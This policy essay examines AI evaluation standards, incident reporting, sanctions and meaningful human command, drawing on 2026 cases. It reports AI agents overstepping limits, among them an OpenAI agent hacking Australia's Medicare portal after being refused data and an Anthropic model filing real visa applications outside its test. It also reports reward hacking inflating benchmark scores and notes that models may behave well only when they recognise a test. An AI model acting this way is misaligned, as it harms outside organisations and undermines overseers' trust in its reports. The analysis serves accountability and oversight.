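METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest estimate, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out would give something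 in between.

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. A company that could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could decide whether the law applied to it.

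GPT-5.4, an earlier model, showed the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI says METR's first estimate for it was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes the model had obtained by cheating. Getting a high score through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend is often called reward hacking.

Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the claim being tested. A forged result is useless to a customer who wants to know whether the model can do a job. But someone worried about hacking may care a great deal that the model found a way around the scoring system, because that is itself a dangerous skill. A standard should therefore set one main scoring rule for each claim before the test starts, define cheating with examples, and specify who reviews doubtful cases. The evaluator should still publish the results under other reasonable rules,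 as METR did, so that readers can see how much the choice of rule affects them.

Evaluators sometimes find that a scoring rule works badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, says they may need to refine scoring after seeing early answers. It says they should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Refining the rule works well if they do it on practice runs and then apply the final version to new runs.

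### What a comparable report must contain

The October 2026 letter *Trust Needs Evidence* calls for results to be comparable across countries. Evaluators don't all have to run the same test, but a regulator in one country has to be able to tell what an evaluator in another measured and whether two scores can be compared.

The network advises evaluators to always judge answers with the same criteria and graders, but it is more flexible about how they obtain the answers. If the aim is to find the best each model can do, giving two models the same prompt may be unfair to the one that the prompt suits badly.

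ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note by Canada's AI safety institute, sets out minimum disclosures for all kinds of evaluations. The note and OpenAI's recommendations together suggest the following contents for a report.

| Item | What the evaluator should report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the test should answer, and the kind of use it represents | NAAIMES, ISED |
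| Ability or behaviour measured | A precise definition, including what it leaves out | NAAIMES |
| Tested system | Version, settings and prompts; also tools, harness and safeguards | ISED, OpenAI |
| Tasks | Type, age and languages, and whether they are public | ISED |
| Elicitation | Each change to the prompts or scoring, with its reason and effect | NAAIMES |
| Budget | Attempts, time, tokens and cost | OpenAI |
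| Scoring | The measure, the instructions to graders, and how far people checked automated scores | ISED |
| Validity checks | Searches for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and awareness of the test, with their effect on the score | OpenAI |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and where the results may not apply | ISED |
| Interests | The evaluator's relationship with the developer | ISED |

The list should also include a dated copy of the scoring rule from before the test. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator chose the rule after seeing the results.

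The Canadian note explains confidence intervals using the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model, which answers 87 correctly, has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so its four-point lead could easily be due to chance. With separate random sets of questions, each model would need to answer about 600 before a four-point gap became statistically significant, and developers often advertise smaller leads.

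When test questions are too dangerous to publish, the note recommends publishing a description of how the evaluator built and checked the test. It also recommends keeping part of any public test hidden. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, its training may have included the answers.

The network's guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore doesn't cover AISI's 122 runs or METR's time horizons, although many of its practices also apply to agents, according to the guidance. UK AISI says the network plans to work on agents next. Until it does, countries have agreed guidance for the easier tests but much less for the tests most relevant to losing control of a system.

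*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the model's settings. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. The data came from public databases, so some of the missing details may exist in other documents. The results are mostly from ordinary benchmarks, and reporting on dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

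### Whether the science is ready for standards

Many evaluation researchers think their own field is immature. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) called the existing system of evaluation insufficient and questioned whether common benchmarks measure what people think they do. Cotra makes a similar argument about the risk of losing control of AI. She writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

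If she is right, an early standard could do harm. Regulators might approve models based on a poor test, and companies would train their models to pass it. The Canadian note also warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting can encourage gaming.

These objections apply much more strongly to rules about passing a test than to rules about reporting one. A standard can require an evaluator to name the model version, the number of attempts and the scoring rule without a proven measure of deception. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, drafted in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Cotra herself wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and developers can learn which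 precautions work. A reporting standard would make that evidence easier to use.

Reproducibility would be most valuable for the most consequential claims in AI safety, but Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that these are often the least reproducible, because companies withhold what others would need to check them. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require reproducibility for papers that make such claims. That would help, but companies publish many of their safety claims in system cards, which they can release without a conference's approval.

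A regulator cannot tell from a test report alone when to intervene, even if the test is good and the report is complete. According to UK AISI, the government institutes failed to agree on how flexible a report template should be. A reasonable compromise is a fixed core, close to the table above, plus sections for each type of test. Passing thresholds could come later, with expiry dates so that regulators have to review them as methods improve.

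Regulators will have to make decisions in the meantime. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes two mistakes, trusting evaluations and ignoring them. One way to avoid both is to treat good and bad results differently. A well-documented failure, even under odd conditions, is enough to require the company to investigate and explain why it will not happen in ordinary use. A clean result is weaker evidence, so it should count towards permission to release a model only alongside working safeguards, monitoring after release and a plan to retest the model when it changes.

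## Accountability: reporting, investigation, sanctions and remedy

An evaluator can show that a model broke into someone else's computers, but that alone doesn't make anyone answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

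A company that publishes a system card has not yet met this definition. It has not addressed its explanation to anyone in particular, readers cannot make it answer questions, and it may face no consequences if the explanation is poor. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, because forums need information, but he insists that the actor must also face possible consequences. These can include fines, bad publicity, or pressure from another body that acts on the forum's findings.

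At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Members questioned him, and the chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The hearing counts as accountability under Bovens's definition, but it was a weak form because the committee could criticise OpenAI and propose new laws but could not fine it for the breach.

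### A responsible executive and usable records

An accountability forum needs someone to question. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear in Sydney. Kwon was senior enough to apologise for the company, but the published accounts don't show that he was in charge of the tests that went wrong.

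California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but not to name a responsible person. A standard could require each company to name one executive who signs every incident report and answers the regulator's questions about it. The executive would need authority to halt a test. Otherwise, the company could give the title to someone junior and blame that person later.

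The executive can't explain an incident without records. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old logs from billions of training and evaluation runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, with about 7,000 dedicated processors and 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If the companies had deleted their logs after a month, most of these incidents would probably still be unknown. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted documents, not logs of what a company's agents did.

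### What companies must report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for those reports. Because the Code is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to show that its delay was justified. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets that state's deadlines. The terms given below for New York's RAISE Act are those Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed it in December 2025.

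| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when | the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | the company discovers the incident | the company determines that an incident occurred |
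| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

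The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: an injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), an injury or death after the developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

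A reporting rule triggered only by harm leaves out the near misses that a regulator could learn most from. Hoefer (2026) describes one from Anthropic in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Nobody was hurt, but the model had acted outside its test on a real government service, and Anthropic did not tell the department until October.

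Three US agencies published a better definition that month. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that ordinary cybersecurity rules treat a computer system as the target of an incident, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The visa applications easily fit the agencies' definition. However, the agencies' document contains only voluntary practices, so a company can ignore the definition without breaking the law.

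The White House has used stronger language. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called incident reporting an obligation, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Developers would know from this that they should report incidents, but not by when or what would happen if they didn't.

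### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, at about 4 or 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed these events from government emails and text messages. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had made the server run instructions sent through the public interface, which let it read parts of internal program files and create a small file of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

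OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. (It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so a count that combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

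The table applies the deadlines to these dates, assuming for the moment that each rule covered the breach.

| Deadline | Counted from the breach (19 June) | Counted from OpenAI's internal record (12 August) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | Due 22 June; 80 days late | Due 15 August; 26 days late |
| 5 days (EU, serious cybersecurity breach) | Due 24 June; 78 days late | Due 17 August; 24 days late |
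| 15 days (California) | Due 4 July; 68 days late | Due 27 August; 14 days late |

All three rules sensibly start the clock after the event, because a company can't report a breach it doesn't know about. If the clock started at the event, OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines before anyone there had noticed the breach. But the later start gives companies a reason not to check their logs, because they never have to report a breach they don't discover. OpenAI's search of its logs would have started the clock.

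The better solution is to keep counting the reporting deadline from discovery and add a separate duty to look for incidents. A standard could require developers to review the logs of any agent with internet access within, say, 30 days of each run, and penalize those that don't. It should also define discovery as the moment when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. New York's word "determines" is weaker, since a company that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't determined anything yet. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had since learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". SB 53 already allows for this by letting companies amend a report later.

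OpenAI was late by every deadline in the table, but it probably broke none of the three rules. New York's was not in force. California's probably didn't apply because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got past an Australian website's defences, but the published accounts do not show that it deceived OpenAI, which the fourth category requires. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A rule based on harm would also treat the incident as minor.

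The EU's rules probably did not apply either. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a Commission official as saying that the AI Act does not cover the testing phase but applies if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The breach of an Australian statistics portal seems unlikely to meet that condition. The voluntary American definition of a control incident fits the breach best, but the agencies published it four months later.

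Even if California's rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell an office in California, not Services Australia. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A standard should require both reporting to a regulator and warning the victim.

Every government that expects incident reports also needs one published contact, with someone on duty at all hours. OpenAI reported an incident to the Australian government by emailing an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later and initially rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

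### Outside investigation

An incident report is the company's own account of what went wrong, so investigators need the power to demand the evidence behind it, including evidence the company would rather withhold.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that it also planned to question top executives and subpoena other organisations. The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings or charges since. It can sue over unfair or deceptive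 practices, but that power does not fit these incidents well, because the agents mostly harmed website owners who had bought nothing from either company.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the EU lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because the companies themselves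 sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* has since reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though it may wait until January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information. A case could depend on whether the law covers tests at all, which lawyers dispute, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies win this dispute, Europe's investigator will be able to impose large fines but will have no authority over the stage at which the 2026 incidents occurred.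 Lawmakers could fix that by tying the duty to the agent's effects on outsiders, whether or not the model is on sale.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Investigators may not know what to ask for until an employee tells them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who sues successfully can recover lawyers' fees.

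The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across something alarming would have to rely on other laws. To be protected, covered employees must also take the information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the right authority.

SB 53 would therefore have been little help to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August. Services Australia is not on the law's list of recipients, and the breach probably did not amount to a catastrophic risk. A better rule would protect any worker, including a contractor, who reports an incident in good faith to a regulator or to the organisation that the agent harmed.

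### Sanctions, and promises that companies can change

A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it wants, but it can be penalized for breaking an enforceable duty even if it no longer agrees with the rule. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept that argument before dropping the pledge.

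SB 53 gives developers' promises slightly more force, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. It endorses independent auditors and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended model behaviour. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described its commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry", and President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord has identifiable actors but no clear forum to hold them to account, and a company that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment. The FTC might conceivably treat a broken public promise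 as deceptive, but it would have to show that the promise was specific enough for a breach to be established.

Legal penalties can be too small to matter. California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI was spending every two days on searching its logs. Europe's maximum of 3% of yearly sales would be $600 million for a hypothetical company with $20 billion in sales.

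Some US officials worry that the threat of punishment makes companies hide incidents. In November the task force asked federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. A month earlier, it had threatened companies with unspecified consequences.

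In theory, penalties can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose a regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering a hidden incident, and the fine is $10 million whether or not the company reports it. A company that reports pays $10 million, while one that keeps quiet pays $1 million on average. If the fine is instead $1 million for an incident reported on time and $20 million for a hidden one, a company that keeps quiet pays $2 million on average, so reporting is cheaper. The concern therefore supports a large gap between the two penalties, but relief from liability should be available only to companies that report promptly and fully.

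There is little evidence that liability caused the delays in 2026. Kwon attributed them to OpenAI's wish to gather facts, and said the company would support mandatory reporting. He had little reason to admit publicly to a fear of lawsuits, but if the company was waiting for more facts, a reporting deadline would do more to prevent delays than immunity would.

Licensing would go further than fines. A regulator could require permission to train or sell the most capable models, and withdraw it after serious violations. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but without a licence it would have to stop training or selling those models. The usual objection, which has some force, is that licences favour large firms. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Newcomers would also have to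 wait for approval while established companies carried on selling.

Thresholds reduce this problem. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet all the criteria for a large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The objection also applies much less to fines set as a share of turnover, which grow with the company, than to fines capped at a flat $1 million, which favour large firms.

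Most recent American proposals would not require a licence. California's governor published recommendations on 18 November that would expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause, in the near future, a disaster that meets the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much harm. The bill would also override some state laws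 on incident reporting and outside evaluation. It is an early draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. Anthropic would itself be regulated under the bill, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the department's powers narrow.

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could fund and certify evaluators, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Such a body could draw on AI companies' expertise, but a government agency would need to oversee it and have the power to overrule decisions that protect its members.

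### Compensation

A fine normally goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the organisation that an agent attacked. Services Australia had to investigate the breach, test its systems and take the portal offline. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and some of these organisations probably can't afford to sue OpenAI.

SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to a California State Senate press release from the law's author. Victims have to rely on general law, such as negligence, which usually requires them to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss, though the developer holds most of the evidence. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according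 to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

His suggestion could become a rule of strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. This would be fair in the Medicare case, because OpenAI chose to run the agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and Services Australia had no say. Victims would also not have to argue over what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices. The standard could require the developer to hand over the relevant logs and pay reasonable investigation and repair costs within 60 days, leaving larger claims to the courts.

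The strongest objection is that owners of badly protected websites would have less reason to fix them. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon himself said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". A court could reduce the payment when the victim had ignored a known flaw, as courts already do in many negligence cases. Any temporary relief from regulators' penalties should not limit victims' claims, because victims did not agree to the experiment and gain nothing from the company's later candour.

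### Who holds the regulators to account

A regulator that can fine a company or shut down its model also has to justify its decisions to someone. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. California's proposed shutdown power needs a similar but faster check. An emergency order could take effect immediately and expire after seven days unless a judge confirmed it.

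These safeguards protect companies from a regulator that does too much. The public also needs protection from one that does too little, and here the law is usually weaker. A standard should require a regulator to publish its decisions with reasons, including decisions to close a case without a penalty, and to remove only what would expose a trade secret or help an attacker. An organisation harmed in the incident should be able to appeal against a decision to take no action.

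The US task force has not met these requirements so far. It discussed its request for looser liability in a closed meeting, and the public learned of the request from an unnamed official. Nguyen makes a related complaint about the government's voluntary process for evaluating models' cyber risks. The White House has refused to describe that process in much detail, so developers and the public cannot judge whether it is rigorous or fair.

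On 23 November, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, but only after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's delay and promised to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The documents showed that the government had delays of its own, and that an official had planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Regulators should have to publish, without being asked, the dates on which they received each report, warned those affected and reached a decision.

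## What meaningful human command means and how a standard can specify it

A rule on human command would make a company decide who is in charge of an AI agent before the agent starts. Investigators usually ask this after the agent has done damage. Two groups worked out most of the idea of human command for other purposes. Arms control campaigners wanted people to keep control of weapons, and European advisers on AI policy wanted people to decide whether to use AI at all.

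### Control over weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued in 2013 that states should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In a memo to diplomats later that year, it divided this control into information, action and accountability. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive step to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Control is not "meaningful" if an operator presses a button merely because a computer recommends it.

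The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, instead requires weapons designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. This view is closer to command than Article 36's wording is, since commanders normally set aims and limits and leave individual actions to others. But "appropriate" makes the directive's wording a poor requirement, because the Pentagon can decide afterwards how much judgment was enough.

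Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo from January 2026 had "apparently" removed the requirement. But a later Bloomberg report from June, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described the requirement as current policy. US senator Gallego (2026) also treated the directive as in force when he wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June. The memo may have changed the Pentagon's priorities without repealing the directive.

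The phrase could still disappear, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. In April, it had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes a future move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but still holds commanders responsible for the timing of operations. A commander could therefore be held responsible for timing that an AI system chose.

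Diplomats have made slow progress on a common rule. On 5 September, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, agreed on a non-binding text after the United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment, but that states including Russia and the United States had weakened it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons.

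Those deletions matter for a standard because they removed properties a tester can examine, such as whether a weapon behaves predictably and whether its records show who decided what. Without such properties in the text, a state could endorse human control and still field a weapon whose behaviour its commanders cannot foresee.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for experts to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. So human control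 of weapons has wide political support but still no binding definition.

### The European idea of command

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in the EU, called for a "human-in-command" approach in a 2017 opinion on AI's consequences for the economy and society. Under this approach, machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. People also decide whether, when and how to use AI, and which tasks to give it. Human command therefore includes the choice to use a machine in the first place, whereas Article 36 had focused on who controlled an attack once a weapon was in use.

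In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission distinguished between three arrangements in its ethics guidelines:

- A human **in the loop** can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- A human **on the loop** can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- A human **in command** can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all.

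These concern different decisions, rather than being degrees of the same thing. A bank clerk who approves every loan that an AI system recommends is in the loop, yet may have no say in whether the bank uses the system or what it optimises for. The bank's head of lending could be in command without seeing any applications.

The expert group noted that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. This is especially true of an agent that takes thousands of steps to finish a job. Command is more practical because one person can set limits for all those steps in advance. But the group described command as an ability and did not say that a particular person must hold it or answer for the results. Article 36's demand for accountability adds that requirement.

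### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and officials used "meaningful" for years without a theory of what makes control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, proposed one in 2018, adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
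- **Tracing:** people can trace the system's actions back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at the moment of action. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash to an earlier decision to drink and drive. In the same way, a person can be responsible for an agent's actions because of the limits they set earlier.

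Suppose a company asks a general-purpose agent to reduce its cloud computing bill, and the agent deletes the backups because they cost the most. The agent has responded to the company's wish to save money but not to its unstated wish to survive a hardware failure. An evaluator could test tracking by changing one of the company's reasons and repeating the task. For example, if lawyers have ordered the company to keep certain records, the agent should leave those records alone even when storing them is expensive.

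The agent that broke into the Medicare portal seems to have failed this test. When a health institute's system refused it non-public data, the agent looked for another way in instead of treating the refusal as a reason to stop or ask someone.

Tracking is hard to apply to general-purpose agents because people's reasons conflict. The developer wants the agent to follow its usage policy, the customer wants the network kept secure, and an employee wants the job done by lunch. Someone outside the company may also have a good reason to object. The theory needs an account of which reasons are relevant. A standard would have to settle this by ranking the reasons, with the law and the company's written limits above an employee's request.

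Tracing has a different problem because nobody may know enough to satisfy it. The developer's staff know how the agent has failed in tests but not how the customer's network is arranged. The network's administrator knows the arrangement but not the test failures, and the employee who typed the request may know neither. It is therefore hard to say that any one of them understands what the agent can do there. Jason Kwon's apology in Sydney does not satisfy tracing either, because tracing requires somebody who understood the risk when the agent started. The published accounts do not identify such a person at OpenAI.

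One solution is to restrict the agent's permissions until a trained person can understand what might go wrong. That person does not have to predict every step. If the agent can reach only 40 test servers, its commander can know the worst likely outcome without knowing how the model works.

Tracking and tracing do not include the ability to stop a system. An agent that tracked human reasons would stop when people wanted it to, but people most need a stop mechanism when tracking has failed. An agent may also follow human reasons in a test because it recognises the test, so a good test result would not justify removing the mechanism.

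### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. The table summarises the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A "provider" develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use | How to measure "effectively" |
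| 14(2) | Oversight aimed at preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | How much risk may remain |
| 14(3) | Measures that fit the risk, autonomy and context, either built in by the provider or specified for the deployer to carry out | When an instruction to the deployer is enough |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | How to test their understanding |
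| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Whether awareness changes their decisions |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | How many errors are acceptable |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they have time to do so |
| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | How quickly it must halt |
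| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | When police, migration, border or asylum authorities may skip this as disproportionate |

These requirements are useful for oversight, and the stop clause goes beyond monitoring. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But overseers do not have to set the system's goals, and Article 14 does not make a named person answerable for the outcome. A hospital could satisfy much of Article 14 with a trained nurse who can override a diagnostic system but had no part in deciding how the hospital would use it.

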